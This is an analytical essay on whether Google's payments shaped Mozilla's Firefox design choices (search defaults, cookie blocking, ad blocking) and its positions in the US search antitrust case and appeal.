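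Google disputed the role of scale. Its lawyers pointed out that Bing roughly doubled in size when it began supplying Yahoo's search, but did not improve as the government's theory predicts. They also cited an experiment by a Professor Fox on how search performs with less user data, and argued that large language models need little or none of it. These objections are serious, especially the one about Bing, which involved a real increase in scale. But they show at most that extra searches were not enough for Microsoft, and Google's lead may still have owed something to the searches its contracts brought in.

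The two readings are compatible up to a point. Users can prefer Google today partly because of contracts Google signed years ago. Mozilla's experience with Yahoo and its Bing tests measure what users preferred once Google was already ahead, so they cannot show how good a rival would have become with more default placements. The Firefox deal also gave Yahoo little chance to catch up, because Google kept most of Firefox users' searches, the browser was already less than half Chrome's size, and the contract lasted only three years.

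Yahoo was also a weak competitor to use for the test. Brian Provost, who runs its search business, testified in 2025 that Yahoo had recently dropped a plan to buy a browser because Yahoo's search would earn less in it than Google's. He described Yahoo's search technology as antiquated. A stronger rival might have kept more of Firefox's users in 2014, although the Bing experiments suggest that Bing, the obvious candidate, would have struggled too.

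Mozilla could replace Google in 2014 because Yahoo was willing to guarantee Mozilla's income for five years, even if users switched to other search engines. A Google rival could still offer a long guarantee, since the new one-year limit applies only to contracts that make Google the default. But any company considering such an offer now knows how few searches Yahoo got for its money.

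## Did Google's money shape how Firefox was built?

Google's payments probably help explain why Firefox does not ask new users to pick a search engine and does not block search ads by default. The evidence that they influenced Firefox's handling of tracking cookies is weaker. Mozilla shelved a plan to block these cookies in 2013, when Google was its main source of income, but began blocking them by default in 2019, when Google was paying it again. After Google restricted a tool in Chrome that the strongest ad blockers need, Mozilla kept it in Firefox. Where the money did influence Firefox, Mozilla seems to have been protecting its own income rather than following orders from Google.

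### How to recognise influence

Google could use its payments to influence Firefox's design, for instance by writing a condition into the search contract or threatening to pay less. Mozilla could also avoid changes that would reduce its search income, without anyone at Google raising the subject. Direct pressure is likely to leave evidence in contracts, emails and testimony, but Mozilla's own caution may leave none, because staff who know where the money comes from may never propose such changes.

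Judging whether Google's money shaped a decision requires knowing what Google stood to gain or lose, what Mozilla did and when, what browsers with other funding did, and what else could explain the outcome. Contract terms, internal documents and sworn testimony are stronger evidence of influence than a decision that happened to suit Google.

If Google's money had been holding back changes to Firefox, those changes should have become easier during the Yahoo years, from late 2014 to late 2017. This period is a further check, but an imperfect one, because Yahoo also sold advertising and Google was still Mozilla's partner in other countries.

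Apple is another useful comparison, because it also receives money from Google but depends on it far less. At a hearing in March 2025, Judge Mehta remarked that Apple would not go out of business without its revenue share, whereas Mozilla had hardly any other revenue. Mozilla quoted the remark in its court brief that year.

### The search default and the missing choice screen

Mozilla has always shipped Firefox with a default search engine. Baker testified that finding information immediately is one of the main things people want from a browser, and Mehta accepted in his 2024 opinion that an excellent default makes a browser better. Google gains from being that default. But Mozilla did drop Google for Yahoo in 2014, and the Yahoo years and its tests of Bing gave it good evidence that its users want Google. User preference is enough to explain the choice of Google, although the payments also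 give Mozilla a reason to choose it.

This explanation fits less well with Mozilla's opposition to a search choice screen, a page that asks people to pick a search engine instead of setting a default for them. The government's proposals in the antitrust case would not have required independent browsers to show such a screen, but Mozilla argued against the idea in its brief.

Mozilla argued, among other things, that choice screens achieve little. Chipty, the government side's economist, testified that Google's share of search in Europe was still well over 90% after the screens appeared there. Antonio Rangel, whose work the government had cited in support of choice screens, put the average fall in Google's share at between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. Mozilla added that Firefox already gives people more choice than a one-time screen would. Its "This time, search with" feature, for example,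 lets them send a single query to another search engine.

Mozilla was also worried about money. Under the government's proposed payment ban, Google would have owed nothing even for users who picked it from the screen. Mozilla called that prospect "disastrous" because Google would keep most of the traffic without paying for it.

Mehta later refused to ban the payments, which removed the basis for that argument. A choice screen would still threaten Mozilla's income. If nearly everyone picked Google from the screen, Google would have less reason to pay Mozilla to make it the default.

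Mozilla's evidence about user preference weakens its case. If most Firefox users want Google, a choice screen would add one click and leave them with the search engine they have now. Mozilla would be the main loser. It does have a product reason to avoid even a small obstacle, since nearly every user has to seek out Firefox and anyone annoyed in the first few minutes can easily go back to the browser that came with the computer.

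Mozilla does support choice screens for browsers. It argued that choice screens for search engines are different because large technology companies use their operating systems to promote their own browsers, whereas Mozilla does not own Google Search. The difference is real, but a browser maker also has a reason to favour a search engine that pays it. Mozilla's positions on both kinds of choice screen help Firefox financially.

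Comparing Firefox with other browsers does little to settle this, since Google also pays Apple and owns Chrome. Mozilla's recent practice is consistent with its argument. It put Startpage in a drop-down menu in the settings, as Rijo reported, so people have to look for it.

### How a cookie tracks someone

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser. The browser sends the cookie back each time it connects to that site, so the site can keep track of who is logged in or what is in a shopping basket.

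Mozilla (2022) gave an example of how this turns into tracking. A news article includes an image hosted by a social media site. When the browser fetches the image, it also sends the social media site's cookie, which lets that site identify who is reading which article. This is a third-party cookie, because it belongs to a site other than the one the person is visiting. A company whose images, buttons or advertisements appear on thousands of sites can use its cookie to build a long record of someone's browsing.

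Google used third-party cookies to target advertising on other companies' websites. Search advertisements depend much less on these cookies because Google can match the ads to the words someone has just typed. Blocking the cookies would therefore hurt part of Google's business without directly reducing Mozilla's search royalties. Mozilla had a financial reason to hold back only if it feared that Google would retaliate.

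### Why Mozilla shelved its 2013 plan

In February 2013 Mozilla began testing a change to Firefox's code by Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student. With the change, Firefox would accept cookies from sites a person had visited and refuse new ones from sites they had not. Mayer wrote in *Next Steps for the Firefox Cookie Policy* (Web Policy, 2013) that the rule came directly from Safari and that almost every iPhone user already had it.

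The patch would have affected Google more than some of its competitors. Google ran its search engine on google.com but did most of its advertising tracking from doubleclick.net, a site that people rarely visit on purpose, so the patch would have protected even people who used Google Search from that tracking. Yahoo used yahoo.com for both its homepage and its tracking, so one visit to the homepage would have let Yahoo keep tracking that person on other sites.

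Even so, Google might not have lost overall. Linux Magazine's *Cookies and Cream* considered whether Google was behind the patch's delay, but doubted it. Google could learn about people from their searches and email, so it might have become more powerful if other advertising companies lost their cookies.

Mozilla had expected to release the change in Firefox 22 that June, but in May it decided to keep testing. Eich, Mozilla's technology chief, gave two reasons in *C is for Cookie*. The rule could block harmless cookies when a company stored part of its site under a second name, such as foocdn.com for foo.com. It could also let through unwanted cookies, because accidentally clicking an advertisement counted as a visit. He promised that Mozilla would still ship a version of the patch that was on by default.

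People disagreed about how much the patch would break. Mayer counted two confirmed cases after about three months of testing, both on little-visited sites. Eich agreed that there had been few problems so far but wanted a larger test. A commenter on his post, who worked in technical support at a large educational organisation, said that a plagiarism checker in Blackboard, a widely used program for running courses, already failed in Safari for this reason. Eich had also heard that a large minority of Safari users had switched the protection off entirely to get sites working.

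Eich was blunter about the commercial risk in a reply to another reader. He wrote that Firefox had many more desktop users than Safari and "We're not going to break desktop Facebook". He added that if Mozilla went out of business by taking bigger risks than its competitors, people would have to ask Google for privacy instead. This is direct evidence that business worries affected the decision, but the worry was about losing users if popular sites stopped working, which would have been a problem whoever paid for search.

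The advertising industry was also pushing back. A Mozilla spokesperson told AdExchanger, a trade publication, that Mozilla had been collecting views from "stakeholders across the digital media ecosystem". The IAB, an online advertising trade body, welcomed Mozilla executives' outreach to the industry but attacked their revised plan as worse than the earlier ones.

That plan relied on the Cookie Clearinghouse, a Stanford project led by Aleecia McDonald. Eich (2013), in *The Cookie Clearinghouse*, said the project would maintain one list of cookies to block and another to allow, so that browsers could correct the simple rule's mistakes. Mozilla would hold the patch until the lists were ready.

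They never were. In November, Salon's *Mozilla loses its pro-privacy cred* (2013) relayed a San Francisco Chronicle report that the effort was on hold. *Firefox cookie blocking effort delayed again, as Mozilla commitment wavers*, on the blog exde601e (2013), reproduced part of the same report. In it, Harvey Anderson, a senior Mozilla executive, said that even a finished Clearinghouse would have to be compared with other proposals, although Eich had made a firm promise six months earlier.

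### The argument inside Mozilla

In 2014 a contributor called rsx11m.pub asked Mozilla to turn the patch on for everyone, since the Clearinghouse had stalled. The request appears in *Back out bug 851606 to enable bug 818340*, on the public bug tracker where Mozilla's staff and volunteers discuss changes to the code.

Several engineers opposed this on technical grounds. Monica Chew said that the patch had broken some of Mozilla's own services and that users had no easy way to fix a site it broke. Chris Karlof pointed out that Mozilla had repaired its service by moving the data from cookies to localStorage, another place where websites can keep information in a browser, and that trackers could do the same. Gavin Sharp, who closed the request, said that the patch caused too much "collateral damage".

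Mayer replied that this was true according to the advertising industry's trade groups but not according to Mozilla's own bug reports. Mayer also said that Eich, who was no longer working on the issue, was probably the greatest obstacle to the patch. The contributor who had made the request asked Sharp for data supporting the claim of collateral damage, but nobody in the discussion provided any. Mozilla closed the request for good about two years later.

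Karlof's objection turned out to be sound. WebKit's *Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking and More* reports that after Safari tightened its limits on cookies in 2019, tracking scripts moved to localStorage and similar methods. But Apple then restricted those methods too. Mozilla could have released the patch in 2013 and done the same, as Mayer and others wanted.

None of this shows why Mozilla's leaders gave up. They faced real technical problems and an angry advertising industry, and they feared losing users. Any of these could have been enough. Nobody in the discussion mentioned an objection from Google. The contributor joked that Mozilla's refusal was "perfect fodder for Firefox/Google conspiracy theories", and another participant replied that things were not that bad.

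### Cookie blocking by default, with Safari ahead

Mozilla returned to the problem in 2015, when it started blocking trackers in private browsing windows. In June 2019 it turned on a newer system, Enhanced Tracking Protection, by default for new users. Firefox 69 extended this default to everyone else on 3 September 2019, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2019). The browser recognised trackers from a list that Disconnect maintained, as described in Mozilla's *Today's Firefox Blocks Third-Party Tracking Cookies and Cryptomining by Default*.

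A tracker could evade the list by setting up a new web address. Mozilla responded with Total Cookie Protection, which gives every website its own "cookie jar". If a social network places a cookie while someone reads a news site, Firefox will not send that cookie when the same person visits a shop, so the network sees two unconnected visitors. Mozilla's *Firefox rolls out Total Cookie Protection by default to more users worldwide* explained that the system applies to all cookies, whether or not they come from a known tracker, and it therefore covers Google's.

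The table puts Firefox's main steps beside Safari's.

| Protection | Safari | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new cookies from sites the user has not visited | Default for years before 2013 | Tested in 2013, never released as the default |
| Dedicated system against trackers | 2017 | 2015 in private windows, 2019 by default for all users |
| Stop all third-party cookies from tracking people between sites | March 2020, by blocking them | June 2022 on desktop, by isolating them |

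Safari took every step that applied to ordinary browsing by default before Firefox did. That is to be expected if dependence on Google had made Mozilla cautious, because Apple could risk annoying Google. It also fits Eich's explanation. Apple could more safely break a few websites, since Safari comes with people's devices, while Firefox users can easily switch browsers.

The timing counts against the idea that Google's money held back default cookie blocking. During the Yahoo years, Mozilla introduced blocking only in private windows and finally rejected Mayer's patch. It introduced default blocking almost two years after Google returned as its main payer, and a year before the two companies extended their contract in 2020. Mozilla went further in 2022, while Google was still paying. Google evidently did not see cookie blocking as a reason to end the relationship, although outsiders cannot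 tell whether it affected the price.

Chrome moved more slowly than Firefox. Google had said that Chrome would block third-party cookies by 2022, but that year AdExchanger's *Inside Mozilla's Anti-Tracking Crusade* described Chrome as still delaying while Firefox kept adding protections. Mozilla also had some influence on Apple, which thanked Mozilla when it published its own anti-tracking policy and said that Mozilla's policy had "served as inspiration".

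### Why Firefox leaves search advertisements alone

Ad blocking affects Mozilla's income much more directly. If Firefox hid the advertisements on Google's results pages, Google and Mozilla would both lose the revenue they share.

Firefox has never blocked search advertisements by default. Its optional strict tracking protection stops many advertisements, but only because they also track users. Linux Adictos' *Firefox experiments with Brave's ad blocker* (2026) listed Brave, Vivaldi and Helium as browsers that include an ad blocker, and said Mozilla had been reluctant to add one because it depends on Google.

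Mozilla has given a different reason for not going further on privacy. The Mozilla engineer Martin Thomson told Fast Company (2024) that further steps would harm the advertising industry and "things that we think are useful" on the web. The magazine described Mozilla as less hostile to advertising than Brave or DuckDuckGo. Mozilla preferred to offer advertisers a more private way of working, and it has its own advertising business.

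Monica Chew had rejected this view of advertising after leaving Mozilla. In a blog post about the research behind Firefox's tracking protection, Chew (2015) reported that the feature cut loading times on leading news sites by 44%. Chew argued that advertising does not make content free, because it burdens users in other ways, for instance with slower pages and malicious software. Chew wrote that Mozilla's leaders needed to recognise that Firefox was "first and foremost a user-agent, not an industry-agent". "User agent" is a technical term for software, such as a browser, that acts for the person using it. The criticism carries some weight because Chew, an engineer, had opposed Mayer's cookie patch and so did not support every restriction on advertisers.

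Mozilla's position has shifted in 2026. Firefox 149 included adblock-rust, the open-source engine behind Brave's ad blocker. Linuxiac's *Mozilla Firefox Quietly Adds Brave’s Adblock Engine* reported that the engine was switched off and came without the filter lists that define what it blocks. In *Firefox browser has started shipping Brave's adblock-rust engine*, shivankaul, a member of the Brave team that develops the engine, welcomed the move as a sign that Mozilla was taking ad blocking seriously.

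Mozilla apparently played this down at first. A reader commenting on Chipp.in (2026) quoted a statement, attributed to Mozilla, that it was only testing a component "to improve how Firefox processes tracker lists". But in June Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, confirmed in an interview covered by PiunikaWeb (2026) that the team was experimenting with a built-in ad blocker. Varma said many people wanted one without having to install an extension.

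Firefox's ad blocker first reached users on the iPhone and iPad. According to Mozilla's *Introducing Ad Blocker for Firefox on iOS*, people have to turn it on themselves, and it does not remove search advertisements or the sponsored links on Firefox's new-tab page. There is an innocent explanation for sparing search advertisements, because the blocker also spares advertisements that other websites serve directly, and search engines serve their own. Still, Mozilla earns income from both search advertisements and sponsored links.

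The comparison with Brave shows that a browser can include an ad blocker and remain usable, and that the technology was available to Mozilla. It does not isolate the effect of Google's money, because the two browsers also have different users. Many people presumably choose Brave because it blocks advertisements, while Mozilla would be changing the web for a much more varied group of users and for the sites they visit. That argument applies to advertisements in general, but it does not explain why a person who has chosen to turn on an ad blocker should still see them in search results, where Mozilla earns most of its money.

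### Why Firefox kept the tool that ad blockers need

Firefox users can block search advertisements by installing an extension, a small program that adds features to a browser. Mozilla has protected the strongest of these extensions even though they reduce its income.

In 2018 Google announced Manifest V3, new rules for what Chrome extensions can do. Under the old rules, an ad blocker could use an interface called blocking webRequest. Each time a page tried to load an image, script or other resource, the browser paused the request and passed its details to the extension. The extension's own code then allowed, changed or cancelled the request.

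Manifest V3 replaced this with an interface called declarativeNetRequest. An extension now gives Chrome a set of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. Each rule consists of an action and the conditions that trigger it, according to Google's developer guide *Replace blocking web request listeners*. A rule might block everything from a particular address, for example. The extension can no longer examine each request and decide what to do, so it can block only what Chrome's rule format can describe.

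Google had a legitimate security argument for the change. An extension that can inspect every request can also spy on its user, and Mozilla acknowledged in 2022 that people had used the old interface to harm users. But Google also earns more when people see advertisements, and the new rules limit the best ad blockers.

Mozilla adopted most of Manifest V3 so that developers could write one extension for every browser, but it made an exception for ad blockers by supporting both the old interface and the new one. TechRadar's *Firefox matches Chrome browser extension changes in the name of security* quoted a statement from Mozilla's developers that they would keep the old interface until there was a better solution for all the uses they considered important. CyberInsider reported that Mozilla repeated the commitment in 2025, when Google began disabling the popular ad blocker uBlock Origin in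 Chrome.

Mozilla could easily have followed Google here, citing compatibility and security, and few people outside the field would have noticed. Supporting ad blockers may also have been good business, since it gave dissatisfied Chrome users a reason to switch, but it forgoes revenue. In a December 2025 interview with The Verge, chief executive Anthony Enzor-DeMeo estimated that blocking ad blockers in Firefox would bring in another $150 million (quoted in Tsai, *New Mozilla CEO*). He did not want to do it because it felt "off-mission".

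If that is a yearly figure, it equals about 30% of Mozilla's royalties in 2024. The interview does not explain how Enzor-DeMeo arrived at it. Much of the money would presumably come from search advertisements that ad blockers now hide, in which case Google would gain too. Allowing ad blockers is the clearest known case of Mozilla giving up search income for its users. But the policy depends on who runs Mozilla, and a chief executive had at least estimated how much money ending it would bring in.

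### Accusations of pressure, and Mozilla's denials

The most specific accusation of outside pressure came in *Hiding Online Footprints* (Angwin and Ante, 2010), a Wall Street Journal article which reported that Mozilla, under pressure from an advertising executive, had killed a powerful tool to limit tracking. Mozilla told the newspaper that it had dropped the tool because it feared that advertisers would turn to sneakier methods and that some websites would slow down.

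Baker published a fuller denial that December on the blog lizardwrangler (2010). Baker said that the story was wrong about the executive it named and about every other company, and that Mozilla made decisions according to its Manifesto. By then the newspaper had corrected a factual error that Baker considered central to the story, but it had not withdrawn the story. In 2013, Mayer still described the circumstances as contested.

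The evidence about the search contract is better. According to an internal document quoted in Mozilla's brief, the agreement "does not restrict in any way" Mozilla's ability to promote user choice. Muhlheim testified that the agreement had never prevented Mozilla from pursuing deals with Google's competitors. Muhlheim knew the contract and was under oath, but Mozilla was then asking the court to let the payments continue. The testimony concerned competition in search, and neither statement covers tracking cookies or ad blocking.

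Among Mozilla's critics, exde601e suspected that the company's source of revenue explained the delay to cookie blocking, and Linux Adictos said much the same about ad blocking, but neither produced a document or a witness. Mayer and Chew, who had worked on the features, instead described a company that was too considerate towards advertisers in general. Mayer blamed Eich and thought Mozilla was repeating the advertising industry's arguments, while Chew blamed the leadership's attitude to advertising. Google's payments may have encouraged that attitude by making Mozilla's income depend on advertising, but neither Mayer nor Chew described Google giving instructions.

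### The decisions compared

The table sorts Mozilla's decisions by whether they served Google's interest. A decision can suit Google and still have a good independent reason, so the last column gives the explanation the evidence best supports.

| Decision | Google's interest | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Making Yahoo the US default in 2014 | Against | Guaranteed income and a wish for more competition in search |
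| Blocking tracking cookies by default in 2019 and isolating all cookies in 2022 | Against, though some of Google's rivals may have lost more | Privacy, after years of testing |
| Keeping blocking webRequest for ad blockers | Against | User choice, with a possible advantage over Chrome |
| Making Google the default from 2004 to 2014 and again since 2017 | In line | Users' preference for Google, together with its payments |
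| Opposing a search choice screen | In line | Protecting the value of the default that Mozilla sells |
| Not blocking search advertisements by default, and sparing them in the iOS ad blocker | In line | Protecting search income, along with a belief that advertising supports the web |
| Dropping a tracking tool in 2010 | Undetermined | Disputed between Mozilla and the Wall Street Journal |
| Shelving the cookie patch of 2013 | Undetermined | Fear of breaking websites, technical doubts and opposition from advertisers |

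## Did the dependence shape what Mozilla argued for in public?

Google's payments clearly shaped Mozilla's position in the US search case, where Mozilla opposed a proposed ban on such payments and warned that it might not survive one. The payments did not stop Mozilla from criticising Google elsewhere or from campaigning for rules that would weaken Chrome. Even in the search case, Mozilla did not fight a plan that Google resisted, which would make Google share data with its rivals. Mozilla also had a public reason to oppose the ban, because search income pays for Gecko, the only major browser engine developed outside the large technology companies.

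### Campaigns against Google's interests

Mozilla's main competition campaign concerns how people end up with the browser they use. Google makes Chrome and the Android operating system, Apple makes Safari and the iPhone's software, and Microsoft makes Edge and Windows. Each can preinstall its own browser, set it as the default and make switching difficult. Muhlheim, the Corporation's finance chief, called this a "very large self-preferencing problem" in court.

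*The future of the web depends on getting this right*, a Mozilla post from May 2025, lists the company's work on the power of large platforms. Mozilla had published reports on the power that Apple, Google and Microsoft hold through their operating systems. In the United States, it had campaigned for the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill to stop the largest platforms favouring their own products, which had not become law. In Europe, it had studied how remedies should work on Android and Windows, to help regulators enforce the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rules for the largest platforms.

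These campaigns, and Mozilla's support for browser choice screens, went against Google's interest in keeping Android users on Chrome. But they would also have brought Firefox more users, so Mozilla gave up little beyond any goodwill it lost with Google, its main customer. They are good evidence that the payments did not keep Mozilla silent about browsers, but weaker evidence of what it would do if its mission and its income conflicted.

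Mozilla's criticism of other Google products is better evidence, since Firefox had little to gain from it. Mozilla told the court in its May 2025 brief that the partnership had never prevented it from criticising Google in public. It cited the Foundation's research on YouTube and its own harsh criticism of the privacy labels on apps in Google's store. These two examples rule out a general policy of sparing Google, but they don't show how often people at Mozilla kept quiet.

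### How an engine gives Mozilla a say in web standards

Mozilla also has technical influence through web standards, which are agreed rules for how parts of the web work, such as how a site sends notifications to a browser. Anyone can propose a standard, but it works only in browsers whose engines support it. If Google proposes a feature and Mozilla declines to build it into Gecko, a website that relies on the feature will fail for Firefox users, which gives its developers a reason to wait or use something else.

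An engine maker can also lead the drafting of standards, as Mozilla did with TLS 1.3, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, and WebPush, which helped ensure that notifications are encrypted in transit.

Three major browser engines remain: Mozilla's Gecko, Apple's WebKit and Google's Chromium. Microsoft, which has far more money than Mozilla, gave up its own engine and now builds Edge on Google's. Several small browsers use Gecko, including Tor, which is designed for anonymous browsing. If Mozilla dropped Gecko, those browsers would have to maintain it themselves or move to an engine from Google or Apple. Those two companies would then decide which web standards worked in practice.

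But Mozilla's influence on standards depends on users as well as code, because developers can safely ignore an engine that few of their visitors use. Firefox once had 32% of the US desktop market, and by May 2025 it had 27 million monthly users in the United States and more than 200 million worldwide. That is still too many for most large sites to ignore, but Mozilla's influence has presumably weakened as Firefox's share has fallen, even though its engine, Gecko, has survived.

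### The ruling that put Firefox's income at risk

The US Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024, after a ten-week trial, Judge Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general web search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarised the reasoning a year later. For more than a decade, Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks to make it the default where people start most searches. Rivals could not get enough searches to compete, and investors had little reason to back new rivals. Google earned monopoly profits from its advertisements and did not have to fear losing its defaults.

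Mozilla's contract was one of those at issue, but some findings in the 2024 opinion helped Mozilla. Mehta called the effect of Google's agreements with independent browsers on US search competition "negligible" and "marginal", because those browsers supplied so little traffic. He also accepted that Mozilla probably used Google's payments to improve Firefox, and counted this as a benefit to competition.

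Fortune (2024) immediately predicted that critics of the ruling would cite the possible damage to Mozilla as an unintended consequence. It expected others to reply that Mozilla had not done enough with Google's money, or that it could sign a deal with Bing. Mozilla had already laid off about 60 people and changed its chief executive that year.

The danger to Mozilla came from the proposed remedies. The government and the states asked for three main ones, which their post-trial brief of May 2025 describes as parts of a single plan. Google would stop paying for distribution, sell Chrome, and share search data and results with rivals. The shared data would help rivals improve their search engines. The payment ban and the sale of Chrome would give those rivals a chance to become the default search engine and so gain users.

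The proposed payment ban would have lasted ten years and covered Google's AI products as well as its search engine. The plaintiffs wanted it because they thought ending exclusive terms would not be enough. By then Google had signed new contracts with Samsung, Verizon, AT&T and Motorola that paid separately for each search point, but a partner still earned the most by choosing Google at every one.

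### Mozilla's case against the payment ban

Muhlheim testified in May 2025 that the ban would be an "existential threat" to Mozilla's business and its mission. Axios (2025) reported that he had called the prospect "frightening" and said it could put Mozilla out of business. Mehta had written in a January order that Firefox "depends on Google's revenue share payments for its very survival".

Mozilla then filed an amicus brief, a submission from a non-party that wants to inform the court. MLex's *Mozilla says it shouldn't have to choose between survival, users’ preferences* (2025) dates the brief to 16 May. The brief formally supported neither side.

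Mozilla argued that the ban would leave it with two choices. It could keep Google as the default without payment and lose about 85% of its US revenue, or it could take money from a search engine its users liked less and lose searches and users, as it had with Yahoo. Either way, it said, it would struggle to pay for Gecko and might have to leave the browser market. Google and Apple would then control web standards, and people who had chosen Firefox for its privacy would have fewer alternatives.

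Mozilla weighed this against the benefit to competition in search, which it considered small because independent browsers accounted for only 2.3% of Google's US search traffic. Mozilla's blog post defines this figure slightly differently, as a share of the US search traffic that Google's contracts cover. If that is right, independent browsers supply an even smaller share of Google's total traffic, which would strengthen the argument.

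There is good evidence that Mozilla would lose revenue. Google is by far its largest customer, and the experiments with Bing give a reasonable idea of what would follow a switch. It is less certain that the lost revenue would end Gecko. Mozilla's savings would last about three years at its present rate of spending, and it would choose what to cut. In its own study of a switch to Bing, quoted in the brief, Mozilla concluded more cautiously that the change would "challenge" its ability to maintain Gecko.

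In that internal study, Mozilla also predicted that without an engine it would be less able to block standards that harmed users' privacy. It expected Firefox to lose users, since many had chosen it because "[i]t isn't built on Chromium". Mozilla produced the study after the August 2024 ruling, when it knew the court would consider remedies, so the study is weaker evidence of Mozilla's private beliefs than a document from before the case would be.

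The government side suggested other ways to replace the money, including more display advertising. Mozilla answered that it would have no income to build that business, and that its privacy commitments limited the kinds of advertising it could sell. DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes on privacy, had suggested that the ban might lead Mozilla to start a search engine. Muhlheim said Mozilla had never considered doing so. Mozilla added that Apple, with far greater resources, had judged a general search engine too difficult and risky.

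Mozilla based its legal argument on the principle that an antitrust remedy should "do no harm". It cited a 2021 Supreme Court decision that warned judges about orders that end up reducing competition. It also cited a 2004 decision in the Microsoft case, in which the federal appeals court in Washington refused several remedies because they were likely to hurt consumers. The same court is now hearing the Google appeal.

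Mozilla made a fairly narrow request, that Mehta exempt independent browsers from any restriction on Google's payments. Google could then have kept paying Mozilla but not Apple or Samsung, whose devices bring it far more searches. Mozilla also wrote that making Google share data did not necessarily raise the same risks for browsers, provided the court protected users' privacy. Google wanted neither a partial payment ban nor data sharing, and asked for little more than an end to exclusive contracts.

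MediaPost's trade-press commentary *Apple, Mozilla, Advertisers Back Google* counted Mozilla among the companies supporting Google, which was fair only on the question of the payments.

### What Mehta decided in September 2025

On 2 September 2025, Mehta refused to ban the payments or make Google sell Chrome. He wrote that ending the payments would almost certainly cause "substantial—in some cases, crippling—downstream harms" to Google's partners, related markets and consumers. The six-year judgment required Google to end exclusive contracts and share some search data with qualified rivals.

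Mehta was partly concerned that a ban on Google's payments might fail. TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026) summarises two outcomes he considered possible. Partners might keep Google as the default without being paid, and Google would then keep its traffic and save billions of dollars. Or they might take money from search engines that he considered worse, and their users would suffer.

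The government's appeal brief quotes Mehta as accepting that a ban "could help restore competition" and that refusing one might weaken the other remedies. He also thought he might return to the question later.

Mozilla welcomed the decision the following week in a post titled *Defending an open web*, which said that Mehta had cited the company's testimony and that the data-sharing remedies would need careful monitoring to restore competition. The post described Mehta as rejecting a ban on payments to "small, independent browsers like Firefox". Mozilla had asked for an exemption covering a small part of Google's traffic, but Mehta rejected the ban entirely, leaving Google free to pay all its partners.

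Nobody can say how much Mozilla's evidence contributed, because Apple, phone makers and mobile networks also stood to lose money. But a small non-profit-owned company that might close is a more sympathetic example than Apple, which Mehta had said would not go out of business. Mozilla's dependence on Google therefore became one of the reasons for leaving Google's payments in place, whether or not Mozilla meant to help Google beyond its own contract.

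Mehta also rejected a proposed ban on retaliation by Google because he found it too vague. The judgment he outlined therefore gave Mozilla no specific protection if its campaigning annoyed Google. Contracts are now limited to a year, so Google has more frequent opportunities to reconsider its payments to Mozilla.

### The argument over exclusivity

Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026, according to PPC Land. In its opening brief that May, Google argued that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it served their users best and earned them the most advertising revenue. Google described this as "competition on the merits", according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*.

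Mozilla filed its own brief at the end of the month. It again supported neither party, but this time it asked the appeals court to reverse Mehta's finding that Firefox's contract with Google was in effect exclusive. As MediaPost's *Mozilla To Appeals Court* reported, Mozilla said the agreement had never contained an exclusivity requirement, "express or implicit". Mozilla took no position on whether Google's other contracts broke the law.

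Mozilla's evidence came largely from the Yahoo years and the later experiments. MLex's *Mozilla tells US court agreement with Google not 'de facto exclusive agreement'* (2026) quotes Mozilla's claim that search engines can win "significant percentages of Firefox search traffic" without being the default. Google carried most of Firefox's searches between 2014 and 2017, while Yahoo was the default, which it could not have done if a default had locked users in.

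This argument works well for Google but less well for other search companies, because Firefox users already knew Google and preferred it. In Mozilla's later test of Bing, nearly three times as many people switched to Google as to all the other alternatives combined. A new search company trying to win Firefox users away from a Google default would have a much harder time than Google had against Yahoo. Startpage has built a following in Firefox without being the default, but it is too small to threaten Google.

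Mozilla and Mehta still meant different things by "exclusive". Mozilla looked at what the contract allowed, while Mehta looked at who held the default. The plaintiffs had gone further, arguing that the payments themselves steer partners to Google wherever users can search, whatever the contracts permit. Mozilla is free to promote rivals, but that does not answer the plaintiffs' argument, because Mozilla earns more when its users search with Google.

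Mozilla's argument that a default does not make its contract exclusive helps Google more than anything else Mozilla has argued in the case. Firefox's traffic is too small to decide whether Google broke the law, but Google can make the same argument about its far larger contract with Apple. The U.S. Department of Justice defended Mehta's finding and added that its case should succeed even if Google were right about the browser contracts.

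Mozilla had its own reasons to contest the finding. The ruling described its main contract as part of an illegal scheme, and Mozilla had made non-exclusive terms a condition since 2004. Mozilla probably also had a practical reason, because a court has less cause to ban payments under a contract that did not contribute to the violation.

### The government's answer on hardship

The Department of Justice and the states appealed the court's refusal to ban the payments. MLex (2026) reported the first version of their brief on 28 July, and they filed the final version on 21 October. They rely mainly on *du Pont*, a 1961 Supreme Court decision about the order in which a judge must consider factors when the government wins an antitrust case.

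On this reading, the judge must first work out which remedies would restore competition. The judge may compare the harm they cause to other people only if more than one would do so, and any doubt about the remedy goes in the government's favour. The government argued that Mehta had skipped the first step. It said he went straight to the losses that Google's partners would suffer and never decided whether competition could recover without a payment ban.

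The facts of *du Pont* resemble Mozilla's situation in one respect, the risk that a remedy would hurt innocent parties. The company had illegally acquired shares, and the trial judge refused to make it sell them because a sale would hurt stockholders. The judge instead ordered it to pass on the shares' voting rights. The Supreme Court overturned the decision because this milder remedy would not work and hardship could not justify it. The government wants the appeals court to treat the losses of Google's partners the same way.

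The government's second argument bears directly on Gecko. The harm to browsers that worried Mehta would occur outside the markets Google had monopolised. Citing a 1972 decision, the government argued that a court may not sacrifice competition in search to increase competition in browsers, because only Congress can make that trade. If the appeals court agrees, Mozilla could lose even if it is entirely right about browser engines.

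The government also objected to the incentive Mehta's approach creates. The more firmly a monopolist is established, the more companies rely on a share of its profits. If their reliance is a reason to allow the payments, then "the most successful monopolists could often be subject to the weakest remedies".

This is a serious problem for Mozilla's position. Google has been Mozilla's main source of income for most of the past two decades, and the longer that continues, the more persuasive Mozilla's warning becomes and the harder it is for any court to act. The objection is weaker against Mozilla's original request in 2025 for an exemption for independent browsers. That exemption would not have rewarded Google much for their dependence, because Google gets so little of its traffic from them.

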